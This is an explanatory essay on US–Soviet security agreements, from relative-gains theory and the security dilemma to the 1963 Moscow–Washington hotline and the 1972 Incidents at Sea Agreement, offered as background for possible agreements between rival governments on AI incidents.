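# US–Soviet security agreements and what they imply for agreements on AI incidents

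## Why rivals find security agreements hard

Between 1963 and 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of security agreements. They set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow for use in a crisis, wrote rules for warships that met at sea, limited their long-range missiles and finally gave up all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Throughout this period, each government was preparing to fight the other, and neither could take the other to court for breaking an agreement. Rival governments face the same difficulty if they want an agreement on AI incidents, meaning harmful or dangerous events that an AI system causes, such as an agent breaking into computers.

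The United States and the Soviet Union signed several security agreements, some of which lasted for decades, although a simple reading of rivalry predicts that both would have refused. Realism, the best-known school of international relations, starts from a dangerous world in which states put power and security first. As the political scientist Robert Jervis describes realism in *Theories of International Relations*, no higher authority protects states or enforces their agreements. In that world, each superpower's willingness to sign a bargain was itself a reason for the other to distrust it.

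### Absolute and relative gains

A state's absolute gains are what it gets from an agreement, and its relative gains are how much more or less it gets than its rival. A treaty worth 3 to one country and 5 to its rival brings both absolute gains, but leaves the first worse off relative to the second.

Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, built the realist case on that gap. His targets were the liberal institutionalists, who held that states can cooperate without a world government and that international institutions help them do it. Grieco thought that they had misread what the lack of a world government does to states. The danger was not only that a partner might cheat. A partner might keep every promise, do better out of the deal, and later turn the surplus into military or bargaining power. He put the idea into a formula:

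U = V − k(W − V)

U is the value that a state puts on the agreement, V is its own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k, a positive number, is its sensitivity to the gap between the two gains. Refusing has a value of zero, so the state signs if U is above zero.

If V = 3 and W = 5, then U = 3 − 2k, and the state accepts only if k is below 1.5. The rival, being ahead, accepts at any k. If the negotiators shift half a point from the rival to the state, the gains become 3.5 and 4.5, and the state accepts as long as k is below 3.5. This small change in the terms more than doubles the suspicion that the deal can survive. When V = W, the bracket is zero and k makes no difference. This is one reason why negotiators between rivals care so much about parity, sometimes more than about the size of the cuts.

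The arithmetic assumes that both sides know V and W. In practice each government makes its own estimate, and *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996) points out that relative gains are harder to assess than absolute ones. Two governments can each believe that the other would gain more, and if k is high enough, both will refuse the agreement even though they cannot both be right.

The formula also leaves k unexplained. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) addresses this problem. Robert Powell objected that the two schools had traced their disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. His model instead traces the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face. A difference in gains matters when the state that gains more can turn it into a military advantage. Cheaper wheat and a more accurate warhead may be worth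 the same to the country that gets them, but the warhead does far more to change the course of a war. An essay on E-International Relations, an open-access site for students of the field, summarizes the result: cooperation has poor prospects when states would lose little by fighting, but becomes feasible when both sides would lose enough to be deterred.

On this view, k rises and falls with the security environment rather than being part of a government's character, so two rivals that cannot agree on one subject in one decade may be able to agree on another in the next. Miller (2025), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, credits Powell's 1994 follow-up article with the blunter claim that the whole debate had mistaken an effect for a cause.

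### The underlying game

How much the gap matters also depends on how each side ranks the possible outcomes. Game theorists model such a situation as a game with four outcomes: both sides cooperate, both defect, or one defects while the other cooperates (which counts as two outcomes, depending on which side defects). In arms control, "cooperate" means holding back and "defect" means building more. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) uses three such games, which differ only in how the players rank the outcomes.

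| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Both cooperate | I defect, you cooperate | Both defect | I cooperate, you defect |
| Prisoner's dilemma | I defect, you cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect | I cooperate, you defect |
| Chicken | I defect, you cooperate | Both cooperate | I cooperate, you defect | Both defect |

Realists adopted a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher are usually credited with discovering it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they were among the mathematicians whom the RAND Corporation recruited after the Second World War to think scientifically about military tactics. In the version Miller gives, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 10. Each player does better by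 defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and lose 5, when they could have lost 1 by cooperating.

Jervis found a real ranking of this sort in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and end up where they started. The memorandum recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

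Rivals have more reason to cooperate when they play repeatedly. With Miller's numbers, each player loses 15 over three rounds of mutual defection but only 3 over three rounds of cooperation. A player who expects one betrayal to end cooperation for good can expect to gain 1 by betraying now and lose 4 in every later round. This deters betrayal only if no one knows which round is the last, because a player in a known last round has no future cooperation to lose. There must also be later rounds, and Miller argues that a game in which one side can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

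In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal accepted that two actors find it harder to cooperate when they care about relative gains, meaning how much each gains compared with the other. But he argued that this concern matters much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and even less when there are more than two competitors.

Grieco's formula shows that mild rivalry makes a prisoner's dilemma worse but doesn't remove the reason to cooperate in a stag hunt. To illustrate, the outcomes in the table can be given 4, 3, 2 and 1 points from best to worst, although treating these rankings as real quantities is a simplification. In the prisoner's dilemma, betraying a cooperative partner beats cooperating by 1 point, and concern for the gap raises that advantage to 1 + 3k. In the stag hunt, cooperating with such a partner beats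 betrayal by 1 point before the gap is counted. Betrayal pays only once k passes 0.5, when the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

When there are many states, two partners who sign an unequal deal both move ahead of everyone outside it, and a government that refuses may watch others take its place. These incentives to cooperate were weak for Washington and Moscow, which were close to the pure two-player case, where Snidal and Grieco agree that relative gains matter most. Much therefore depended on whether a given subject was a prisoner's dilemma. Missile numbers plausibly were, but a war that starts because a radar operator misreads a screen is different, since neither side gains from the other's mistake.

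Grieco answered both critics in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He argued that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it, and that Powell's model was constructive but incomplete because it left out other reasons why states are sensitive to gaps in gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows, this time without the assumptions Grieco had objected to. Powell defended the value of trying different assumptions about preferences and constraints.

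For the superpowers, the important objection to Powell is that a lead can help a state in negotiations even when nobody could win a war. Grieco's original worry covered bargaining power as well as military power. So k, the weight a state gives to relative gains, may fall a long way when war becomes too destructive to fight, but not to zero.

Miller would reject the distinction altogether. He argues that anything important enough to fight over can be divided, and that a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other, so all gains are relative. His example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed what China held and so denied India part of what it wanted, whatever goodwill followed. His argument seems right for territory, but it is harder to apply to a crisis line meant to prevent accidental war, because the two sides are not dividing a fixed number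 of avoided accidents.

### The security dilemma

Two rivals may be unable to stop arming even when both are content with what they have. Jervis's 1978 article explains this through the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make another less safe, even if neither wants to attack. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy of that size could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, and British assurances about its purpose did not change what the ships could do.

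Leaders who do not see the security dilemma make it worse. They know that their own weapons are for defence, assume that the rival knows it too, and conclude that a rival who arms in response must be planning an attack.

Jervis identified two conditions that ease the problem. One is that defence has the advantage over attack, so that it is easier to hold territory than to take it. He split this into whether it costs more or less than a dollar to offset a dollar of the other side's attacking forces, and whether it is better to strike first or to wait. If defence is cheaper, each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies down. A crisis can turn into a war that nobody wanted if there is an advantage in striking first. In 1914 the European powers believed that attack had the advantage and rushed to mobilise. They soon learned that trenches and machine guns favoured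 defence, and Jervis remarks that had they known this earlier, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead.

The other condition is that each side can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. A government can then protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and can treat their purchases of offensive weapons as a warning. Negotiators also have an obvious category of weapons to ban. The distinction is often hard to draw. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the wars, said that it depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Jervis conceded that no clean definition exists but thought that many cases were clear enough, such as fortifications, which cannot be used to invade.

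He combined the two conditions into four possible worlds, and gave each a nuclear version.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | The most dangerous world. Both sides rely on missiles that a first strike could destroy. | A milder security dilemma. Both sides rely on well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each. |
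| **Offensive and defensive forces differ** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Both sides rely on missile submarines, and both are good at hunting them. | The safest world. Both sides rely on missile submarines that neither can find. |

Jervis argued that although nothing could stop a nuclear missile, deterrence gives the same result as a defensive advantage. Under mutual vulnerability, where each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, an attack makes no sense because the attacker will perish too. Both sides can have this protection at once. It was also fairly cheap, and in 1978 Jervis put the cost of deterring a direct attack on the United States at less than one percent of national product. Neither side has a purely military reason to match every increase in the other's forces, since protecting a retaliatory force costs less than threatening one.

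Under mutual vulnerability, a shield over cities becomes an offensive weapon, because a country that could protect its population could attack with less fear of retaliation. Jervis cites the fear of this as one of the reasons for the American–Soviet treaty on missile defences. The MIRV, a missile that carries several warheads, each aimed at its own target, also favours attack. With single-warhead missiles, an attacker has to use more than one missile to destroy one of the enemy's, so striking first uses up its missiles faster than the enemy's, but one MIRV can threaten several missiles. Jervis warned that if both sides relied on land-based MIRVs, they could recreate the most dangerous world in the table.

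Jervis's argument agrees with Powell's here. If neither side can win a war, a lead of a few hundred missiles gives little advantage, and k should be low. The arrangement also keeps both players in the game, which repetition requires. Jervis also describes a case that Grieco's formula cannot express, because the formula can only count a rival's gain against an agreement. Around 1960, some American analysts held that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters. A rival that does not fear for its missiles has less reason to fire them early, so its gain in safety also makes the other side safer.

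Jervis acknowledged two objections to this argument. If leaders or their allies believe that nuclear superiority matters, it will matter in a confrontation, because the side that thinks itself stronger will hold out longer. And if a nuclear war could consist of limited, gradual strikes, having more weapons would be an actual advantage. He thought both objections rested largely on beliefs that American statements could change, but he also reported some evidence that Soviet planners were not satisfied with deterrence and wanted a real defence. The weapons made both sides vulnerable, but this had a calming effect only if people accepted it.

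Later theorists have questioned other parts of the scheme. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) attributes the waste of an arms race to deterrence rather than to uncertainty about the other side's aims. Arming to deter makes peace less valuable to the state that pays for it, which gives its rival reason to arm in turn, and the cycle repeats. This suggests that reassurance about intentions, which talk can sometimes supply, would not by itself end an arms race. Trager's *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) extends the model and finds conditions under which a greater advantage for attack leads to better outcomes, so Jervis's first condition is better taken as a tendency than as a law.

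### The price of one betrayal

Governments cooperate extensively on trade and money even though they have no common authority over them. Charles Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, took this as a sign that anarchy alone cannot explain why cooperation on security is so much harder. He drew on Jervis's remark that conditions are best for cooperation when a state would not suffer greatly if the other side cheated but would lose a great deal over time if cooperation broke down. Lipson thought such conditions were more common in economic matters. A country whose partner imposes an illegal tariff loses some exports and can complain and retaliate the next year, but a country that has dismantled its missiles while its rival hid some may not survive to retaliate.

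Suppose an agreement that both sides keep is worth 10 to a government. If the government would lose 10 when the other side cheats, signing is worthwhile as long as the chance of cheating is below one half. If it would lose 990, the chance must be below one in a hundred. The government needs to be much surer of compliance when it has more to lose, even if the rival and the benefits are the same.

That is why verification, the means by which each side checks that the other keeps an agreement, takes up much more of the history of arms control than of the history of tariffs. Lipson notes that opponents of SALT II, the missile treaty of 1979, emphasized how hard it would be to monitor. He also observed that in the early 1980s, when both sides most needed to cooperate on strategic weapons, cooperation became harder as each grew more afraid of a pre-emptive strike.

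Jervis had suggested two ways round the problem. The first is inspection, which cannot guarantee that a rival will stay peaceful but does give warning, and warning is much of what a nervous government wants. The second is to divide a large agreement into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other complied before risking more, and loses little if it did not.

### Two kinds of agreement

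The superpowers' agreements differ greatly in how much they put at stake. Risk-reduction agreements cover communication, notice or conduct without limiting either side's forces or capabilities, while arms limitation agreements cap, cut or ban weapons.

In Grieco's terms, a risk-reduction agreement tends to have a small gap between W and V, because both sides avoid the same accident and neither gives up a weapon. The loss from a betrayal is usually modest as well. If Moscow had left a message on the crisis line unanswered, the United States would still have had all its missiles. An arms limitation restricts the weapons that can turn a gap into military advantage, so a government that complies while its rival cheats is left weaker. The theory therefore suggests that rivals will reach risk-reduction agreements earlier than arms limitations, and with less verification. The arms limitations are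 harder for it to explain. Something had to make the gap matter less, and mutual vulnerability is the obvious candidate.

The main agreements, with one later American–Chinese attempt to borrow from them, are these:

- **20 June 1963:** the hotline agreement, for a direct link between Washington and Moscow.
- **25 May 1972:** the Incidents at Sea Agreement, on the conduct of warships and military aircraft.
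- **26 May 1972:** the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, on missile defences, and the interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), on long-range missile launchers.
- **29 May 1972:** the Basic Principles of Relations, a general code of conduct.
- **22 June 1973:** the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, a second code of conduct.
- **18 June 1979:** SALT II, on long-range missiles and bombers, which never entered into force.
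- **8 December 1987:** the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which lasted until August 2019.
- **19 January 1998:** the US–China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, on safety at sea.

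## The Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963

The hotline agreement is about a page long, plus a technical annex, and does not limit any weapons. Diplomats had discussed ways to prevent accidental war since the 1950s, but the two governments set up a direct link between their capitals only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when letters between the two leaders took half a day to arrive.

### Letters in the Cuban missile crisis

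On 26 October 1962, while American warships were blockading Cuba, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy, offering to keep Soviet ships from carrying arms to the island if the United States promised not to invade it. A messenger delivered the letter, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). The embassy translated it and dated its telegram 7 p.m. (noon in Washington). The White House received the text at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, about eleven and a half hours after the letter reached the embassy.

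According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a history on the blog Electrospaces, Moscow sent a second, tougher message before the White House had finished answering the first. Both leaders then communicated through the media instead. On 28 October Khrushchev announced on Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy answered the broadcast before the official text had reached him, as he explained in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962). Broadcasting was fast, but it made concessions public.

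Thomas Schelling, a nuclear strategist, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested a direct link to American officials in 1958 (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*). Soldiers and diplomats reportedly disliked the thought of a president talking to Moscow without going through them. In 1962 both governments included better communications in their proposals for general disarmament, but the Soviet version could not be separated from the rest of the Soviet programme. An American working paper of December 1962 instead offered several measures that the two sides could adopt singly or together. Six months later, although they were still nowhere near agreement on disarmament, they signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) on the link, which took effect the same day.

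### How the line worked

The hotline carried only text, although films show it as a red telephone. Writing gave each leader time to think and left a record, and it avoided the risks of an interpreter working at speed. Each side wrote messages in its own language, and the recipient translated them.

Under the memorandum, the main circuit was a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried technical messages and served as a backup. The United States paid for the cable from Washington to London, the Soviet Union paid for the cable from Moscow to Helsinki, and they split the cost of the section between London and Helsinki. Each government supplied four sets of teleprinters, which are typewriters that print incoming telegraph signals, to the other so that both capitals could print the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets.

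The line opened on 30 August 1963. It ran at 66 words a minute, so Khrushchev's letter of some 3,000 words would have taken about 45 minutes to send. At the American end, in the Pentagon, two-man military teams worked eight-hour shifts under an officer who was also a translator. Civilians staffed the Soviet end. Washington sent a test message every even hour and Moscow every odd hour. The messages were usually poems or passages about nature, art or music, and were never political.

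The hourly tests mattered because the cable was fragile. *Cryptolog* (1983), the National Security Agency's in-house magazine, lists a manhole fire in Baltimore, a Finnish farmer's tractor, a fishing trawler and a Copenhagen bulldozer among the causes of failure, and the radio link took over each time.

Encryption posed a harder problem. The messages had to be secret from everyone else, but neither government would show the other how it protected its own secrets. Their solution was the one-time tape, a reel of random characters as long as the message. A teleprinter turns each character into five binary digits. The cipher machine compares these with the next five digits on the tape, and sends a 0 where the two match and a 1 where they differ:

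- message 10110 and tape 01101 give 11011, which goes down the line;
- 11011 and the same tape, 01101, give back 10110 at the other end.

An eavesdropper who intercepts 11011 learns nothing about the character, because each possible tape would turn it into a different character and all tapes are equally likely. This works only if the tape is truly random, stays secret and is never reused, so the operators destroyed each tape after use.

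Because secrecy depended on the tape, the machine could be an ordinary product. The two governments chose the ETCRRM II, which a Norwegian firm sold for about $1,000. Each country made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital. Couriers had to keep supplying fresh tape, but neither side had to reveal its own ciphers or trust one designed by the other.

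### The June 1967 war

Israel attacked Egypt on the morning of 5 June 1967, after three weeks of mounting tension with Egypt and Syria, both Soviet allies. At 7:59 a.m. Washington time, a message from the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, arrived over the hotline. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode describes it as the first substantive message since the line opened. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, discovered only then that the hotline ended in the Pentagon, not the White House, and ordered a connection between the two.

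President Lyndon Johnson approved an answer at 8:47. According to the archive's note on the *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967), Moscow received it at 8:59, exactly an hour after Kosygin's message reached Washington.

Simon and Simon count 19 messages between the two leaders from 5 to 10 June, plus a retransmitted telegram from the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. None was longer than 500 words. Kosygin's averaged 99 words in Russian and Johnson's 167 in English.

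Some of these messages did what the line's designers had hoped. On 6 June Johnson objected to Soviet press reports that American forces were taking part in the war, and told Kosygin that "you know where our carriers are". American diplomats had made the same complaint with little effect, but after his message Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had joined the attack on Egypt. They had not, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press, although Kosygin never told Johnson what the inquiry had found. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, two days later, Johnson used the line to explain why American ships and aircraft were moving in the area. Kosygin passed the explanation to Egypt and told Johnson he had.

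The line was much less useful for negotiating. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, settled its terms for a ceasefire during the night of 5–6 June, but Kosygin did not send the message setting them out until about ten hours later. When Johnson's answer arrived, the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations had already been talking for some 40 minutes, and the American ambassador had to pass on its contents himself. The leaders could now reach each other in minutes, but Soviet diplomats still waited hours for instructions from their own government. The ambassadors agreed on the text of a ceasefire resolution.

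The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June, when Israeli troops were advancing into Syria. Kosygin warned that unless Israel stopped, the Soviet Union would take the necessary steps, "including military". Six messages followed in little more than three hours. Johnson replied that Israel had accepted the ceasefire and did not mean to take Damascus, and asked for Soviet help in reaching the Syrian government, since the United States no longer had an embassy there. He made no counter-threat on the line. Kosygin confirmed that he had contacted Damascus, and the fighting wound down. The hotline delivered Kosygin's threat quickly, but it also allowed Johnson's reassurance to arrive before Moscow had to decide whether to act on the threat.

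### Later crises

Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which either side used the hotline during the Cold War, but when they wrote, scholars had ready access only to the correspondence of 1967. The list of uses is also uncertain. According to *Cryptolog*, President Richard Nixon used the line in April 1969 to ask for help in finding survivors of an American plane that North Korea had shot down, but Simon and Simon date the next use after 1967 to 1971.

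Neither government was obliged to use the hotline for its most serious messages. Both used it during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, but not for the message that most alarmed Washington. On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote that if the United States would not join him in sending forces to Egypt, he might have to consider acting alone. His ambassador read the letter to Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, over an ordinary telephone, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces that night.

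In December 1979 Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and President Jimmy Carter protested to Brezhnev over the hotline. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. Carter publicly rejected the explanation, and the troops stayed. Faster communication could not settle the dispute because the two sides already understood each other well enough.

The hotline was apparently not used in other cases where a mistake was possible. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* gives two examples: a false alarm in November 1979, when American warning computers showed what looked like a full Soviet missile attack, and the NATO exercise Able Archer in November 1983, which the Soviet Union took for possible preparation for nuclear war. A hotline helps only if someone realises that the other side may be misreading events. In 1983 the Soviet government most needed reassurance, but NATO was running the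 exercise.

### From a crisis line to routine notice

One remedy was to decide in advance which events required a message. On 30 September 1971 the two governments signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, usually known as the Accident Measures Agreement. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify the other of:

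- any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war;
- unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create such a risk;
- planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other country.

The first two duties depended on each government's judgement of the risk. They also did not clearly cover a fault inside a country's own computers, which was the problem in November 1979. The duty to announce launches was more precise but narrow, since it did not cover a Soviet test missile that landed on Soviet soil.

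On the same day, the two governments agreed to replace the main cable with two satellite circuits, one on the American-backed Intelsat system and one on the Soviet Molniya system. The satellites entered full service in January 1978. The main link then no longer depended on equipment in third countries, and if one system failed, the other would still work. *Cryptolog* reported that the American ground station for Molniya was down for a total of 35 minutes in 1983. An *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1984) added fax machines, which could send maps and charts, and the operators retired the teleprinters in 1988.

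In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, wanting a separate channel for ordinary notices, agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow with a permanent link between them. Officials at the centers exchange the notices that agreements require, which leaves the hotline free for the leaders. Proposals for a US–China line on AI incidents would also have to settle which messages go between officials and which go between leaders.

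The launch-notification agreement of 31 May 1988 gave the centers regular work. Each side must announce every launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, and must give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. This applies wherever the missile lands, which closed the gap left in 1971. Because every such launch must be announced, neither side has to judge whether one might look alarming.

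These arrangements have outlived several of the treaties that limited weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, has expired. *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) examines the consequences. The hotline, the Accident Measures Agreement and the 1988 launch-notification agreement did not depend on New START. When Russia suspended its participation in that treaty in 2023, it promised to keep announcing launches under the 1988 agreement. Since 2008 the hotline has run over a secure computer network, with e-mail for the leaders' messages and chat for the operators. The presidents speak over a separate voice link, and in 2013 the two countries added another for cybersecurity incidents. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the hotline carries in 2026, because a 1985 presidential directive let the president decide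 whether to disclose even that it had been used.

### Did both sides gain equally?

The hotline looks close to ideal under Grieco's formula, which lowers an agreement's value to a state when its rival gains more than it does. The two governments received the same equipment and shared the costs, and each controlled the tapes for its own messages.

Equal access did not guarantee that both sides would benefit equally in a particular crisis, though. Simon and Simon make a serious case that Moscow used the line in 1967 to stall and to hide its intentions. The line stayed silent from 12 May to 4 June, when a warning might have helped to prevent the war. Kosygin had inspected the equipment before the fighting began and remarked that it might soon be needed. His message of 5 June was vague and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Simon and Simon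 infer that the Politburo had approved a text drafted before the war, perhaps to buy time for Arab armies that it expected to do well in a longer fight.

The evidence is circumstantial. A government that expected a war and wanted to stay out of it would also have checked its hotline and prepared a draft. Simon and Simon themselves consider Soviet intentions difficult to establish without better access to reliable Soviet records. If the message was a diversion, it achieved little. Johnson's reply went out within the hour and urged Moscow to support a ceasefire in the Security Council. Israel had already destroyed much of Egypt's air force, so delay was hurting the Soviet Union's allies.

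The threat of 10 June is better evidence of an unequal gain. Simon and Simon judge that the gamble succeeded for Moscow, because the fighting ended before its allies suffered further losses, but they give most of the credit for the peaceful outcome to level-headed decisions in Washington. Moscow could have made the same threat through an ambassador, though. The hotline added speed, which had a drawback for Moscow too. A Soviet intelligence officer had instructions to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but by the time they met, the leaders' exchange had made the answer out of date.

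The line also gave an advantage to whichever government could make decisions faster, which in 1967 was usually the American one, and it let the superpowers settle matters that concerned their allies without consulting them. These advantages were small compared with a lead in missiles, and neither side could accumulate them for a later war. A government could also decline to use such a line and lose almost nothing, as Chinese officers later did when they left calls from the American military unanswered.

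## The Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972

The hotline connected the two governments, but it was little help to an American captain whose ship was in the path of a Soviet destroyer. American and Soviet crews could have started fighting before either government knew they had met. The Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas, which the two governments signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, gave those crews a common set of rules. It is a risk-reduction agreement, and both navies kept building ships as before.

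### Collisions and mock attacks

In the 1950s the most dangerous encounters were in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to locate radars, and the Soviet Union shot some of them down. McKinney's review of naval historian David Winkler's *Incidents at Sea* (2019) puts the number of airmen who died in that period at more than a hundred. By the autumn of 1960 satellites had begun to take over this reconnaissance. But in July of that year the American submarine *George Washington* fired a ballistic missile from under water, and the Soviet Union started to rebuild its neglected navy. It first sent out spy ships disguised as trawlers, which followed American aircraft carriers and sometimes collided with other vessels. These ships were unarmed, so a collision was unlikely to lead to shooting. Soviet warships joined them in the second half of the 1960s.

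By then, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012), both navies routinely harassed each other. Crews flew low over ships, steered at each other to see who would turn first, and pushed hull against hull, which sailors call shouldering. They aimed weapons at each other, and at night they shone searchlights onto the bridge, which could blind the officers steering the ship. A mock attack looks like a real one until somebody fires, so the targeted captain had to guess which it was.

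Carriers were easy to obstruct because they have to hold a steady course while planes take off and land. In May 1967, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan as it manoeuvred to keep Soviet ships from disrupting flights from the carrier USS *Hornet*. A Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes at another carrier, the USS *Essex*, and on 25 May 1968 it crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting one more, killing the whole crew.

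These encounters resembled the game of chicken, with a collision as the worst outcome for both sides. Two rivals in that position have an interest in agreeing beforehand which of them will turn away, even if they agree on little else. According to a speech published by the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, both sides also feared that an unexpected clash between heavily armed ships could lead to a world war. McKinney mentions that Soviet leaders were apparently worried in particular that one of their own young, inexperienced officers might do something rash.

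The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Nobody has fully explained the delay. McKinney complains that Winkler interviewed or wrote to almost every important American but used almost no Russian sources, so Soviet motives have to be inferred from the circumstances. In August 1968 Soviet troops crushed the reform movement in Czechoslovakia, and the following January a new American president took office, neither of which favoured quick negotiations. While the Soviet fleet was small, harassment probably hurt the Americans more, since they had the carriers. By 1970 the Soviet Navy had much more to lose. It could put more than 200 ships into a single exercise, and in April of that year one of its warships had a serious collision with an American destroyer.

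### Two rounds of talks

The first round of talks took place in Moscow in October 1971 and the second in Washington in May 1972. John Warner, then under secretary of the Navy, led the American side. According to Smith's encyclopedia entry, *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the two navies needed only two sessions of nine days each because naval staffs discussed practical matters away from political attention.

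The main dispute was over a Soviet proposal for a fixed minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft. The Americans wanted general duties of care, based on the international rules for preventing collisions (the "Rules of the Road"). A fixed distance would have been easier to enforce, because radar can show whether a pilot has broken it, while two navies can disagree about whether a pass was cautious. But it would also have put a moving exclusion zone around every Soviet ship. Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer, treats the proposal as an attempt to win concessions on where American forces could operate. In Grieco's terms, it risked a gap in gains, because the navy that depended more on close observation would have given up more.

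The Soviet side gave way on the understanding that the two navies would return to the question of distances, but they never settled it. Moss reports in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that in 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, then chair of the Russian parliament's defence committee, was still complaining that the agreement specified no distances.

The Americans also insisted on leaving out encounters between submerged submarines. Smith doesn't say why, but a possible reason is that submarines depend on staying hidden. A rule that made an American submarine signal to a nearby Soviet one, or keep away from it, would have revealed that the American submarine was there. It would also have made it harder for each navy to hunt the other's missile submarines. The agreement therefore didn't cover one of the most secret kinds of encounter between the two navies, and one that involved nuclear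 weapons.

In the same week as the first round, the two governments announced that President Richard Nixon would visit Moscow the following May, which gave the negotiators a deadline. Herbert Okun, the deputy head of the American delegation, reacted by saying "Baby, we have a deal here", because he reasoned that leaders want agreements to sign at summits. The second round ended days before Nixon left. Warner, by now secretary of the Navy, signed for the United States, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander who had built up the Soviet fleet, signed for the Soviet Union. The missile agreements of the same week got most of the attention.

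### The rules

The agreement has ten short articles.

| Article | Content |
|---|---|
| I | Defines the ships and aircraft covered: warships, naval support ships and military aircraft with a crew on board. |
| II | Commanders must observe the letter and spirit of the Rules of the Road. |
| III | Ships must stay well clear of each other, and must not hinder the other side's formations or its ships when they are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. They must not aim weapons at the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges. Ships on surveillance must keep a safe distance. |
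| IV | Pilots must approach with the greatest caution. They must not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. |
| V | Ships must signal before they launch or land aircraft. Aircraft must show lights in the dark when they can. |
| VI | Each side must give notice by radio, as a rule three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. |
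| VII | The navies must exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés. |
| VIII | The agreement renews itself every three years unless one side gives six months' notice. |
| IX | The two sides must meet every year to review how the agreement is working. |
| X | A committee must study further measures, including fixed distances. |

Most of Articles III and IV addresses a particular kind of harassment from the 1960s. The articles allow surveillance, which both navies valued, but prohibit the parts of it that could sink a ship. A Soviet spy ship could still follow an American carrier for weeks, as long as it stayed out of the way, and an American patrol plane could still photograph Soviet cruisers.

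The wording leaves a lot to the judgment of the people on the spot, since "well clear" doesn't specify a distance. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, quotes a duty on surveillance ships to avoid "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance", but many things could count as embarrassing. The agreement also applied only on the high seas, so it gave no guidance to warships close to the other country's coast, where the two governments disagreed about the law.

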